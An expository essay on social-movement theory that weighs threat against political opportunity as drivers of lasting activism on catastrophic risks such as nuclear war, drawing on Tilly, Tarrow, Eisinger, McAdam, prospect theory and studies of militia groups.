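# Threat and opportunity as drivers of lasting activism on catastrophic risk

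## What threat, opportunity and mobilization mean

Activism on catastrophic risk is collective effort to prevent an enormous disaster, such as nuclear war, extreme climate change or, in the newest campaigns, the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence. Scholars of social movements disagree about what draws people into such efforts and what keeps them there. Some emphasize threat, the prospect that things will get worse, while others emphasize opportunity, the signs that action can succeed.

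The disagreement matters in practice because public concern about a catastrophe can collapse while the means of causing it grow. According to Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), 64 percent of Americans in 1959 named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 percent did, although the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the partial test ban treaty of 1963 than in the five years before it. Many activists, like the general public, had come to believe that the era of nuclear crisis was over (*How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Peace Magazine). Explaining such a fall requires careful wording because scholars use threat, opportunity and mobilization in more than one sense.

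### Threat, opportunity and grievance

In *From Mobilization to Revolution*, a founding text of the field, Tilly (1978) defined opportunity as the extent to which governments or rivals are vulnerable to new claims that would advance a group's interests if they succeeded. He defined threat as the extent to which others look likely to make claims that would harm those interests.

Tilly then gave both a size. Let the change in the group's fortunes run from −1, the complete obliteration of its interests, through 0 to +1, their complete realization. Multiply that change by its probability. For a threat, the relevant probability is that the loss will occur if the group does nothing; for an opportunity, that the gain will occur if the group acts. The larger the product, leaving aside its sign, the more collective action Tilly expected. A group that sees a one-in-ten chance of losing everything therefore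 faces a threat of 0.1, exactly as large as that of a group certain to lose a tenth of what it has. (Tilly also suspected that a threat moves people more than an equal opportunity does, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.)

In 2001 Tilly and the sociologist Jack Goldstone revised the definitions of opportunity and threat, and Tarrow (2011) adopts their version in *Power in Movement*. Opportunity becomes the probability, as people perceive it, that protest will bring about the outcome they want. Threat becomes the harm a group expects, which is less tidy than the original definition because it includes both harm from protesting and harm from staying quiet. These should have opposite effects, since fear of arrest keeps people at home while fear of losing their land or their lives may bring them out. For catastrophic risk, it is more useful to define threat narrowly, as the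 loss a group expects if it does not act. The harm that comes from protesting fits better under repression, where Tilly had put it in 1978.

Under these definitions, threat is not simply the opposite of opportunity. A group can expect terrible losses and see no way to prevent them, or see an easy win on a minor issue. It can also face high threat and high opportunity at the same time.

Tarrow uses "political opportunity" more specifically, for features of the political environment that encourage collective action by changing what people expect to come of it. These include new access to decision makers, splits among elites, new allies, and a decline in the state's ability to repress. Tarrow sensibly resists stretching the term further, because almost any change in the world would then count as an opportunity and no evidence could show the theory to be wrong. Efficacy is the belief that acting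 together will make a difference, so it describes people rather than their political environment. Opportunity can exist without it, as when a government is ready to give way but its opponents still think protest is pointless.

Threat and opportunity both differ from grievance. Almeida (2019), in *The Role of Threat in Collective Action*, uses grievance for the everyday troubles people experience and the feelings those troubles arouse. Grievances can last for decades without anyone protesting. An opportunity gives people an occasion to act on an old grievance, whereas a threat sharpens the grievance or creates a new one. Tilly describes an example from the English county of Suffolk in 1765. The grievance was the miserable parish relief payments on which poor villagers had long lived at home. The threat was a plan to replace those payments with confinement in workhouses. In August, crowds spent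 a week going from one workhouse to the next, pulling the buildings down and demanding that the overseers promise not to rebuild.

### Mobilization and demobilization

Tilly used "mobilization" to mean both the resources under a group's collective control and the process of increasing them. A union that doubles its membership has therefore mobilized further only if it can call on more of its members' time, money or loyalty. Ideally, Tilly wrote, one would measure mobilization by estimating both the value of the resources a group nominally controls and the probability that members will deliver them when asked. He knew of nobody who had come close to doing this for any set of groups.

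Tilly also distinguished mobilization from collective action, which is the joint action itself. A union with a full strike fund is highly mobilized even when it is not on strike. A looser definition, the people and resources committed to collective action, is more practical for following movements over many years. Protest turnout, membership, donations and volunteer time are all signs of mobilization in this sense.

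Demobilization is a lasting fall in that commitment, whatever its cause. Temporary lulls don't count, since every movement has them between its big days. Resources can perish, but Tilly thought it was more common for control over them to pass to somebody else, as when soldiers come home after a lost war and their time goes back to their families. People can also demobilize without changing their minds, since an activist who has a child or moves to another cause may be just as worried as before.

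### Perceived danger and actual danger

The actual danger of a catastrophe is its probability and severity, while the perceived danger is how likely and how severe people believe it to be. People can act only on the danger they perceive. Tarrow makes the same point about opportunities, and even says that "objective" ones do not exist, because an opening that nobody notices mobilizes nobody. People can underestimate or overestimate an opportunity. Before 1989, citizens in Eastern Europe did not know how weak their governments were, so they held back from protests that might have succeeded. During the Hundred Flowers campaign in Mao's China, critics of the regime believed an apparent opening was real, and the authorities used it to identify and repress them.

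Public perception of the nuclear threat can differ widely from the actual threat. In *How to Save the World*, a study of what activists can learn from the history of nuclear protest, Meyer argues that an issue's public visibility doesn't necessarily reflect its urgency. Meyer points to the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists set to show how close they think the world is to disaster. It began at seven minutes to midnight, went back to seventeen at the end of the Cold War, and by 2023 stood at ninety seconds, when most people gave nuclear weapons little thought. The clock reflects expert judgment, and it is hard to see how the risk could be measured directly.

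That difficulty calls for some caution in interpreting the fall in concern after 1963. Boyer argues that nuclear fear depends on the size and nature of the arsenals and on how likely people think it is that anyone will use them. The arsenals grew, but relations between the superpowers improved, so Boyer allows that the decline in fear had "a certain rational basis". The growth of the arsenals therefore doesn't by itself prove that people were wrong to worry less.

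The polling figures also need careful interpretation. A question about the nation's most urgent problem measures attention, and a worry can slip down the list because another has risen above it. Many people evidently still feared nuclear war in 1965, the year of the 16 percent figure. When a power failure blacked out the northeastern United States on the evening of November 9, many assumed that a nuclear war had begun.

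### Threats from hazards and threats from policies

Almeida sorts the threats that set off protest into four broad kinds: economic problems, damage to public health or the environment, the erosion of rights, and state repression. Pollution and global warming fall under health and environment. The erosion of rights includes what Almeida calls policy threats. These are decisions by officials that would take away rights or protections or lead to war.

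Catastrophic risks tend to fall on both sides of this distinction. A nuclear arsenal is a hazard for as long as it exists, while a decision to deploy a new missile is a policy threat, with a date, a budget and somebody to blame. In Tilly's original definition, every threat comes from another group that is pressing a claim, so a hazard alone does not qualify. Someone has to connect it to a decision. Almeida notes that many scholars think activists must first define the harm a threat causes and persuade people that a particular party is responsible.

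The two can also end separately. A government that cancels the missile removes the policy threat but leaves the rest of the arsenal in place. Meyer thinks nuclear movements shrink in roughly this way, with mobilization falling once political institutions appear capable of managing the problem, even if they have not solved it.

### What starts a movement and what sustains it

A shock can bring crowds into a square within days, but neither that shock nor any other necessarily explains who is still attending meetings five years later. Tilly distinguished three ways in which groups come to pool their resources. In defensive mobilization, they respond to a threat from outside, often through routines they already have, as European peasants did when they used their village networks to chase out a tax collector. In offensive mobilization, they respond to a chance of gain. In preparatory mobilization,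 they build up resources for threats and opportunities that have not yet arrived. Tilly's example is the nineteenth-century trade union with its fund for strikes and hard times.

Preparation is the most difficult of these, because members give up something now for an uncertain benefit later, and each would do better to let the others make the sacrifice. Work against a catastrophe that may be decades off, or may never come, looks much like preparation, even when a sudden alarm set it going. Tilly developed his scheme for strikes, tax revolts and similar actions, so this is an extension of it. Still, it suggests why a movement might start easily but struggle to last.

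The part of a movement that lasts is usually its organizational base, meaning the groups, networks, money and experience that turn concern into action. Almeida calls this base "resource infrastructure", expects threats to produce stronger and longer mobilization where it is dense, and argues that so many threats produce no campaign partly because this infrastructure is unevenly distributed. A base can also survive with hardly any public participation. On the eve of the Hiroshima anniversary in August 2023, while a big-budget film about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was in cinemas, the Oak Ridge Environmental Peace Alliance marched to a plant in Tennessee that makes components for nuclear weapons. Meyer could make out no more than a couple of dozen marchers in the group's own photographs.

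### Why catastrophic risk is a special case

Most threats that bring people together are visible or already partly under way, as the workhouse was for the villagers of Suffolk. Tilly's simplest assumption about perception was that a group expects the trend in how others treat it to continue, so a group under increasing attack expects more attacks. There is no such trend for a catastrophe that has never happened. Meyer observes that nuclear destruction could come without warning and that the weapons are far from most people's lives. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank, whom Boyer quotes, said in 1967 that missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled, and so we scarcely think of them."

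People therefore judge the danger from indirect signals, such as weapons tests, accidents, international crises, civil defense drills and officials' statements. In the 1950s the signals were hard to miss. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, began to show up in wheat and milk. But a signal can grow or fade without any change in the danger it stands for. Fallout from the tests was a real harm, but it didn't measure how likely a nuclear war was. Once the superpowers tested only underground, the fallout scare lost its main source, though the missiles stayed in place.

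Slow or distant dangers leave still more to interpretation. Almeida suggests that such threats are more likely to produce a movement when activists and community leaders can convince others that a sustained campaign is the best response. This gives unusual influence to those who interpret the danger, including officials who say it is under control. Events also seldom show who was right. Workers who ignore the threat of a wage cut find out at the end of the month whether they were wrong, but people who stop worrying about nuclear war would learn of their mistake only when it was too late to act. Those who campaigned against nuclear war, meanwhile, cannot show that it would have happened without their efforts.

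### How to measure mobilization

Researchers most often measure protest by counting events. Biggs (2015), in *Size Matters*, reviewed 41 articles from seven leading journals and found that 83 percent counted events and 66 percent used no other measure. Counting events gives a vigil of ten people the same weight as a march of a million. Most events are small, and a few huge ones supply the majority of participants. The NSPE, a nationally representative study of protest in the United States, puts the average event at 61 people, so a single march of 6,100 has as many participants as a hundred average protests. Biggs also found that the correlation between the number of events and total participation ranged from 0.10 to 0.64 across several sets of data on demonstrations, strikes and riots.

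Biggs gives an example of how badly the choice of measure can mislead. City A has two demonstrations, one of 100 people and one of 100,000. City B has three, two of 100 people and one of 100,000. City B has 50% more demonstrations than City A, but its total attendance is only about 0.1% higher.

| Measure | City A | City B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 2 | 3 | 50 percent more protest in B |
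| Average size | 50,050 | 33,400 | 50 percent more protest in A |
| Total participants | 100,100 | 100,200 | almost no difference |

Biggs favors counting total participants, which seems right for measuring how many people a cause can bring out. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project of Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut, collects public reports of all kinds of protests held in the United States since 2017. It grew out of an effort to estimate the size of that year's Women's March.

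Total headcounts don't show how long people stay, so researchers who study strikes also count participant-days, the number of participants multiplied by the days each takes part. Tilly found that French strikes went from small and long to large and short between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so a headcount alone would exaggerate the growth in the time workers spent on strike.

An organization's membership can also hold steady for years while fewer members come to each march. In Tilly's terms, the organization nominally controls the same resources, but the probability of delivery falls. Turnout may instead drop because leaders have stopped calling marches and put the money into lobbying, even if members remain as committed as before. Low turnout alone doesn't show which has happened, but donations and volunteer hours can help.

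Participant totals also count actions rather than people. A thousand people who march ten times in a year add ten thousand to the total, as do ten thousand people who march once and never return. These are nearly opposite outcomes for lasting activism, and telling them apart requires membership renewal records or surveys that follow the same people over time.

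## The case that political opportunity drives mobilization

People can endure a grievance in silence for a long time, then build a movement around it within a year or two. A grievance that has stayed roughly the same can't explain the sudden change, so scholars in the political opportunity tradition look to changes in the prospect of success. They argue that people put up with a bad situation while protest looks futile or dangerous, and act when the government seems likely to give way, or at least unlikely to hurt them.

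Tarrow gave this tradition's boldest statement in the 1994 edition of *Power in Movement*. He wrote that even groups with mild grievances and few resources may mobilize when opportunities open, while groups with deep grievances and plenty of resources may not if they lack opportunities (quoted in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, Goodwin and Jasper's 1999 critique of the tradition). For catastrophic risk, this would mean that frightening people achieves little unless they also see a government that might listen.

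Strikes during the Great Depression illustrate Tarrow's argument well. Workers normally strike more when employers need labor and less when jobs are scarce. Yet in the 1930s French and American workers struck and occupied factories on an unprecedented scale, while British workers did not and the Nazis crushed the German labor movement. Unemployment threatened workers in all four countries. Tarrow attributes the difference to the reforming governments that took office in the United States in 1933 and in France in 1936, which were willing to change economic policy and reluctant to help suppress strikes. Germany adds little to the comparison, since almost any theory would predict that terror would stop strikes. Britain is the more useful contrast, though it surely differed from France and the United States in other ways.

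### Eisinger's curve

Eisinger (1972; published in a journal in 1973) first explicitly used the idea of political opportunity, in *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*. Eisinger took a random sample of cities with between 100,000 and a million people and kept the 43 whose newspapers were available on microfilm. Assistants read each paper from May to October 1968 and recorded marches, sit-ins, pickets and rallies aimed at city government. They left out riots, campus protests and demonstrations against the Vietnam War. They found 120 protests, ranging from none in five cities to eleven in Milwaukee.

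Eisinger compared two hypotheses. If protest comes from frustration alone, it should be most common where the government is most closed to outsiders. If it also requires some hope, it should be most common where the government is partly open. Protest is dangerous and useless in a repressive city, and people in a fully responsive one can get what they want without it. In a partly open city, people see that the government can change but lose patience with how slowly it does.

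The second hypothesis fitted better. Elected mayors have to please voters, whereas city managers answer to the council that hired them, so Eisinger treated having a mayor as a sign of openness. Sixty-five percent of cities with mayors had three or more protests, compared with 31 percent of cities with managers. Black residents also protested more where their share of council seats came closer to their share of the population. But protest was also more frequent in cities where relatively few people were managers or business owners, which Eisinger took as a sign that a small group held the resources needed for power. The cities with the most protests combined an elected mayor with some form of citywide council elections, which make it harder for a minority concentrated in one district to win seats.

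The evidence for a curve is weaker than its later influence suggests. Having a mayor explained 12 percent of the variation in protest, and adding two electoral rules raised this only to 17 percent. City size correlated more strongly with protest (0.46) than any of the political measures did. Because the data cover little more than a single summer, they show that some cities were more open than others, but not that protest rose in any city as it opened up. Eisinger firmly rejected the frustration hypothesis but called the support for a curve "moderately suggestive".

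In the same data, officials met or spoke with protesters in 58 percent of cases and made concessions in 15 percent. Eisinger thought such occasional success was necessary, because organizers who never win anything eventually run out of recruits.

Eisinger deliberately excluded riots, though some later accounts describe his work as a study of them. Lieske's *The Conditions of Racial Violence in American Cities* (1978) did examine riots, using 334 disorders in 119 cities. Like Eisinger, Lieske proposed a curved relationship, in this case between rioting and black political development.

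### McAdam's political process model

*Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency, 1930-1970* (McAdam, 1999; first published in 1982) covers four decades of black protest in the United States. Its political process model has three parts. Political conditions must become more favorable. People need organizations to act through. Black protesters had black churches, black colleges and the southern chapters of the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organization. People also need what McAdam calls "cognitive liberation", meaning that they come to see their situation as unjust and believe that they can change it together. A political opening is therefore necessary in this model but doesn't produce a movement by itself.

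The political opening for the civil rights movement began with the decline of the cotton economy after 1930. Huge numbers of black southerners moved north, mostly from states where few black people could vote to seven industrial states that could decide a presidential election. By the 1940s their votes were valuable. If they had split the other way in 1944 and 1948, the Republican Thomas Dewey would have beaten Franklin Roosevelt and then Harry Truman. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer 2004), a review of the whole tradition, adds from McAdam's account that lynchings became less common, which made organizing less dangerous, and that the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools in Brown v. Board of Education encouraged people to think change was possible. *Understanding the Civil Rights Movement* (2022), an introduction to McAdam's work in the journal *Catalyst*, treats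 economic forces and class interests as the more fundamental causes, which affected the movement through political opportunity.

In *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement*, written for his book's second edition, McAdam (1999) puts more weight on the Cold War, when racial segregation became a liability in the competition with the Soviet Union. Domestic politics doesn't easily explain why Truman took a bigger risk on civil rights than Roosevelt, who was in a much stronger position. Roosevelt won by a landslide in 1936 but kept silent on race and refused even to support bills against lynching. Truman set up a civil rights committee and in 1948 ordered the gradual desegregation of the armed forces, which provoked southern Democrats into running their own candidate for president. McAdam's revision makes the history more convincing, but it also shows how readily a scholar who knows that a movement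 took place can find another opportunity to explain it.

### Tarrow's dimensions of opportunity

Tarrow's list of what counts as an opening has grown. According to Kriesi, it had three entries in 1983 (access to politics, the stability of political alignments, and potential allies) and gained a fourth, conflict among elites, in 1989. Later versions include a decline in repression.

New political access gives people a way to act and a reason to think it might work. In the late 1980s, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev held the country's first national election that was even partly competitive. The rules reserved a third of the seats for representatives the Communist Party controlled, but independent candidates gained legitimacy by running, and voters saw something close to a real campaign.

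When political alignments shift, politicians who are unsure of their majority look for new supporters. Groups they could once ignore gain bargaining power, as black voters did after many moved north. Conflict among elites also helps challengers, because one faction may gain by encouraging a challenge to another, and a divided government finds it harder to respond consistently. For example, Boris Yeltsin, then a senior Communist official in Moscow, gave informal support to a conference of reformist discussion groups that had few resources and little trust in one another.

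Outsiders can also make up for a movement's own weaknesses. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations protected civil rights workers, which Meyer notes made organizing safer. Declining repression also reduces what people stand to lose by taking part. When Gorbachev removed the threat that the Red Army would intervene in Eastern Europe, democracy movements spread across the region.

Once some people use a political opening, others may follow, because an early success shows that the authorities are vulnerable. In Italy between 1965 and 1975, workers, students and religious reformers all joined the same wave of protest. Tarrow therefore treats opportunity as something movements partly create for one another.

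### How movements decline

If political opportunity drives mobilization, activism should decline when opportunities close. Anne Costain's study of the American women's movement, as Meyer describes it, follows McAdam's approach and links demobilization to political defeats and government neglect. In Italy, some protesters turned to violence, which gave the government a justification for repression and made taking part riskier for everyone.

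Eisinger's curve implies that movements can also decline because access improves. When institutions take up an issue, people can pursue it by voting, lobbying or serving on committees, which are usually less demanding than protest. Tilly found that in Britain, a more democratic Parliament drew popular politics into such channels over a long period. In Italy, where there was also repression, some activists moved into conventional politics and moderated their demands. Meyer gives a similar explanation for why nuclear movements fade.

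Members of an absorbed movement may still care and contribute. Meyer cites a comparison of four European countries in which Switzerland had by far the most participation for its population, mostly through membership and conventional politics. France had the least participation but the most confrontational protests. A researcher who counted only street clashes would have ranked France above Switzerland. Similarly, if marches shrink after officials invite a movement to take part in policymaking, its members may simply have moved to committee work.

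The cause of a movement's decline also affects what might reverse it. A movement that shrank because it lost access to institutions should recover when it regains that access, whereas one that shrank because institutions absorbed it may recover when they shut it out.

### Tests against rival explanations

Histories like McAdam's start with a movement that did arise, so they can't show how often political openings go unused. Meyer found relatively few studies that tested political opportunity against other explanations, and judged that the theory, as those studies framed it, generally did not perform well. Of the eleven tests listed in Meyer's review, five support the theory, four go against it and two are mixed.

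Even that tally overstates the support for the theory if threat and opportunity are separate. Two of the favorable studies, on student coalitions and right-wing militias, found that threat encouraged organizing, and they count as support only because Meyer's tally treats threat as a kind of opportunity. A third found that sympathetic allies helped homeless people's campaigns influence policy, which is different from bringing people into the campaigns. A fourth, Lieske's, found that political openings reduced rioting. Only the fifth found that opportunity increased mobilization. Allies and a favorable party system raised membership in the Townsend clubs, which campaigned for old-age pensions during the Depression.

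Some of the unfavorable results also aren't about mobilization, such as those from a study of when American states gave women the vote. But a study of protest by homeless people found that hardship and resources explained mobilization, while political opportunity did not. Another study found that resources mattered more than opportunity to the founding of suffrage organizations. Meyer blames both the tests, which mostly used narrow measures of formal institutions, and the theory's supporters, who didn't agree on what it predicted.

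Jeff Goodwin ran the widest test in the review. He had a large team read a hundred books on different movements and look for four kinds of political opening: more access, divided elites, elite allies and less repression. At least one appeared in 59 of the books. Growing access appeared much more often in nondemocratic settings, although scholars had developed the theory mainly in democracies. In at least a third of the cases where opportunities mattered, access was shrinking. These figures are rough because the sample included artistic movements such as the Harlem Renaissance, the readers often disagreed about how to classify a case, and some of the books were written without any thought of looking for political opportunities.

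Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003), in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, ran a more demanding test on the movement for which McAdam had built the model. They counted the nonviolent protests in the *New York Times* index each year and estimated the effects of opportunities, grievances and organization together. With the other factors held constant, years of divided government had about 2.3 times as many protests as other years. Protest also increased with the strength of northern Democrats in Congress when a Democrat was president. Each additional black member of Congress was associated with about 11 percent fewer protests, as one would expect if institutions were absorbing the movement.

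Another of their results is fragile because it rests on only two elections. Before 1968, protest was much higher in years when a Republican incumbent ran for president, which they attribute to Cold War pressure on Republicans to support civil rights. Those years were 1956 and 1960, and 1960 qualifies only because they counted Vice President Richard Nixon as an incumbent. The Montgomery bus boycott was under way in 1956 and the sit-in campaign in 1960, so these may simply have been big years for the movement.

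The study gives less support to the premise that grievances are constant. Protest rose with the income gap between black and white families, with American deaths in Vietnam, and with black unemployment up to a rate of about 12 percent. A larger NAACP membership also increased protest in most versions of the analysis. The study's only measure of threat, reelection campaigns by Republican presidents from 1968 onward, did not increase protest, but a single indirect measure is a weak test of the rival theory. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that opportunity, grievances and organization all contribute. Because they counted events, their results are weak evidence about turnout.

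Scholars outside the United States have also questioned treating grievances as a constant. Somma (2023), in *Resource Mobilization and Political Process Theories in Latin America*, considers the political process approach useful in the region. But Somma explains that many scholars there resisted resource mobilization theory, which is closely related, because it played down the suffering caused by poverty and repression. Some of them had experienced that repression.

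### The objection that the concept is too elastic

Goodwin and Jasper attribute the mixed results to how political opportunity is defined. If it means anything that helps people act together, the claim that movements need it is true by definition. A narrower definition, such as McAdam's list of four items (an open political system, unstable elite alignments, elite allies and less repression), fails to explain many real movements. Other contributors to the volume containing that list added more items, including the legitimacy of the state and the international environment. One study of the American movement against intervention in Central America in the 1980s even counted President Ronald Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the activists were protesting against his policies.

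A fixed list of opportunities wouldn't solve the problem, because the same condition can help or hinder mobilization. Powerful allies bring a movement resources but can take away its independence. Elections may start a debate about an issue or divert attention to the candidates' personalities. Repression often keeps people at home, yet indiscriminate state violence in Central America at first drove more people into opposition. Eisinger's curve has a similar weakness, because protest can fall when a system is either too closed or too open. Almost any fall will fit the curve unless the researcher says beforehand where on it the case belongs.

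Protest also surges when access is closing. The modern gay rights movement grew rapidly after the Stonewall riot of June 1969, a few months after Nixon's inauguration had ended a long period of liberal Democratic dominance. McAdam conceded that the movement seemed to arise as opportunities were contracting, and thought that expanding opportunities explained few of the movements inspired by earlier ones. Goodwin and Jasper infer that if most movements are inspired by earlier ones, expanding opportunities can't explain most movements.

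Defenders of the approach have responded by broadening it. McAdam accepted that the focus on opportunity had been "excessively narrow" and argued that threat also matters, especially in democracies, where people expect the state to respond and face few barriers to organizing. Goldstone (2004) proposed looking beyond opportunity to the whole set of relationships among officials, allies, opponents and the public. These changes make the theory more realistic but also harder to test, because researchers have even more factors to choose from.

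Meyer distinguishes groups that start outside politics from those already inside. Marginal groups may need a political opening before they protest. Well-established constituencies, such as the largely middle-class peace and environmental movements, already have other ways to exert influence and may protest only when they lose them. Improved access would then increase protest among marginal groups and reduce it among established ones. This prediction can be tested if researchers classify the groups before looking at who protested.

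It also gives up much of the original argument. Meyer finds that bad news about policy and a loss of influence both improve the established groups' prospects for mobilization. The same pattern appears among environmentalists and on both sides of the abortion conflict in the United States. Such movements may therefore find it easiest to mobilize people when they are least likely to win the new policies they want, and often the most they can achieve is to stop things from getting worse.

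## The case that threat drives mobilization

If established movements recruit best when they are losing ground, bad news may mobilize people more than good prospects do. In 1978, Tilly similarly expected people to do more to prevent a loss than to win an equally likely gain of the same size. By this reasoning, a village with an even chance of losing its common land would fight harder than one with an even chance of gaining the same acreage.

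Tilly thought threat mobilizes people more readily than opportunity partly because pursuing an opportunity usually means organizing in a new way. Peasants who could chase off a tax collector through familiar village routines had much more trouble sending a delegation to the capital to ask for lower taxes. He also thought that people value their possessions more once somebody tries to take them. Finally, people tend to see a threat to one of their interests as a sign that the others are in danger too, but they rarely see a single opportunity as a sign that everything is about to improve.

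Tilly offered this as a hypothesis. If he was right, politics should be conservative, because groups that already have power will fight harder to keep it than to extend it. But the hypothesis applies unevenly to catastrophic risk. Few communities have an established routine for resisting a missile program, so much of the organizational advantage disappears and the case rests more heavily on psychology.

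### Losses and gains in prospect theory

A year after Tilly's book appeared, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now, and that they give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on this idea. They asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure sums of money, and from the typical answers they estimated a value function. If x is the size of the change in dollars, then:

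- the value of a gain is x^0.88
- the value of a loss is −2.25 × x^0.88

The multiplier of 2.25 is the estimate of loss aversion. The exponent is below 1, so each additional dollar matters a little less than the one before.

Suppose a government either offers a family a new $100 subsidy or cancels a $100 subsidy the family already receives. The gain has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. The loss has a value of −2.25 times that, or about −129.5. A new subsidy would have to be worth about $251 to matter as much as losing the old one.

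The same function implies that people will take risks to avoid a loss. An even chance of losing $200 or nothing has a value of about −119, slightly better than the −129.5 for a certain loss of $100. The theory also adjusts the probabilities, which here makes the gamble look even better. By similar reasoning, a tenant who faces certain eviction might risk arrest at a protest.

When a catastrophe may never happen, activism is the sure loss and doing nothing is the gamble, so people who prefer to gamble on losses would stay at home. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which would make them more likely to act. Their value function flattens as losses grow, so a loss ten times as large weighs only about 7.6 times as much. The difference between a terrible war and the end of civilization may therefore move people less than its size would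 warrant.

Applying these findings to social movements is an inference. In the experiments, each student chose for themselves and the choice determined the outcome, whereas a person who joins a march barely changes its chance of success. Loss aversion can make the stakes feel larger, but it doesn't remove the temptation to let others do the work. Threats and opportunities in politics are also rarely equal in size, so historical cases can show that threats mobilize people, but not that they do so 2.25 times as strongly as opportunities. Field experiments on threat appeals offer a more direct comparison.

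### Accidents, disrupted routines and moral shock

Sociologists have tried to explain how a threat overcomes that temptation. Edward Walsh studied the communities around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Walsh argued that some grievances arise all at once, contrary to the view that grievances are a constant background, and called them "suddenly imposed grievances". Organized opposition near the plant was small before the accident. Tens of thousands of people from the surrounding towns fled their homes, and residents of those towns later set up new groups.

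The accident also led to a dispute over the plant's second, undamaged reactor, which its owner wanted to restart. The dispute lasted until 1985, so residents had a policy threat to oppose long after the emergency ended. Nationally, the accident enlarged an existing movement. The encyclopedia article *Environmental movement* dates the spread of anti-nuclear activism beyond local protests to the mid-1970s, and puts attendance at the largest demonstration after the accident, in New York in September 1979, at 200,000.

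David Snow and three colleagues generalized from this kind of case in the journal Mobilization (1998). They proposed that people become more likely to act together when something interrupts, or threatens to interrupt, the routines they take for granted. The interruption can be an accident, an unwelcome intrusion into a neighborhood, a sudden loss of the means of subsistence, or a change in how a prison treats its inmates. The argument helps explain why long-standing hardship so often produces no protest. People who have been poor for years have found ways to cope, which a sudden eviction destroys. According to Almeida, Snow and colleagues drew on prospect theory to argue that possible losses motivate groups more than possible gains.

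Their argument doesn't fit catastrophic risk well. A nuclear arsenal doesn't disrupt daily life until it is used. Fallout in milk and evacuations after an accident do, so one would expect people to mobilize more readily over a dangerous technology's side effects and near misses than over the worst thing it could do.

In *The Art of Moral Protest* (1997), James Jasper used the term "moral shock" for an unexpected event or piece of information, such as a photograph, that outrages people so much that they become inclined to act, whether or not they know any activists. This matters for distant dangers, because a plan or a scientific finding can shock people before it has disrupted their lives or affected them in any other way.

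Shock doesn't always lead to action, and Jasper recognized that many people resign themselves to unwelcome changes. Shock may also be less effective at drawing people into some movements than others. In 1995, Jasper and Jane Poulsen compared American protesters and found that moral shocks had often drawn strangers into animal rights activism, while opponents of nuclear power had more often joined through friends and earlier activism.

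An accident like Three Mile Island can impose a grievance, disrupt routines and cause moral shock in the same week, so it is difficult to tell which of them led people to mobilize. The distinction matters more after the emergency, because routines return and outrage fades, while a dispute over restarting a reactor can go on for years.

### Almeida's four kinds of threat

Walsh, Snow and Jasper focused mainly on how people experience a threat. Almeida instead classifies the conditions that produce threats, and calls these conditions structural threats. The examples below come from Almeida's survey.

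| Kind of threat | What people stand to lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic problems | Jobs, land, housing or affordable goods | Argentina's movement of unemployed workers in the late 1990s and early 2000s |
| Damage to health or the environment | Physical safety and long-term health | The New York climate march of September 2014, with up to 400,000 people |
| Erosion of rights | Rights and protections they already have | Protests after the 2009 coup in Honduras, with up to 400,000 people |
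| State repression | Freedom, safety or life | Black Lives Matter, which had a reported 37 chapters by late 2016 |

Unlike many other threats, an attack on rights, such as a canceled election, puts a large part of the population in the same position on the same day. Factory closures may harm just as many people, but in different towns and different years. Almeida cites a count of 310 major protests in support of democratic elections in 92 countries between 1989 and 2011.

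Repression is the least predictable of the four, because it can deter people or provoke them. It can also change what they are willing to do. In El Salvador, the military regime held four fraudulent national elections in a row between 1972 and 1978. After several rounds of huge nonviolent demonstrations, many supporters of the center-left opposition gave up on elections and backed the insurgents.

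Critics could object that this list is too broad because some bad news comes before almost any movement. Goodwin and Jasper made a similar objection about political opportunity. The problem is worse because the four kinds are not exhaustive, as Almeida admits. Most of the examples are also cases in which people protested, although some research includes threatened communities that stayed quiet. *Threat Assessment and Collective-Action Emergence* (Einwohner and Maher, 2011), for example, includes such communities during the Holocaust. A stronger test measures the threat in many places or years, including those with little activism.

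### Lost jobs and the militia movement

*Structural Social Change and the Mobilizing Effect of Threat* (Van Dyke and Soule, 2002) examined which conditions predicted the number of patriot and militia groups in each US state as these groups spread in the 1990s. The groups were right-wing and hostile to the federal government, and the militias were organized along military lines. Every state had some, but the numbers differed widely. The study used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary a lot from place to place, and found more groups in states that had lost more manufacturing jobs and family farms. An analysis of 300 counties gave the same result.

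Freilich and Pridemore (2005), in *A Reassessment of State-Level Covariates of Militia Groups*, reexamined the question with different measures. Losses of farm jobs still predicted more militia groups, but general economic deprivation did not. This roughly fits prospect theory, since people in a poor state have not necessarily lost anything recently. But they found no relationship with the empowerment of women or minorities, which militia members might also have seen as a threat. A hospitable political climate made no difference either, so the results don't support political opportunity theory.

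Later work by Benjamin Crost, an economist at the University of Illinois College of ACES, examined anti-government extremist groups, including militias, between 2005 and 2013. According to the college, each additional percentage point of unemployment went with about two more groups per state per year. The number of groups nationwide rose from 128 in 2007 to 807 in 2010, while unemployment rose by about five points. At two groups per point in each of fifty states, unemployment would account for about 500 of the 679 additional groups, assuming it caused the increase. But Barack Obama won the presidency in the middle of the period, which may have alarmed many of the same people for other reasons.

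All these studies compare places, so they can't show that the people who lost their jobs were the ones who joined. They also count groups, which might have five members or five hundred. The counts come from organizations that monitor extremism, and counting errors could affect the results. Militias complained mostly about gun control and federal power and did not campaign to reopen factories, so somebody had to persuade people that the government was responsible for their decline.

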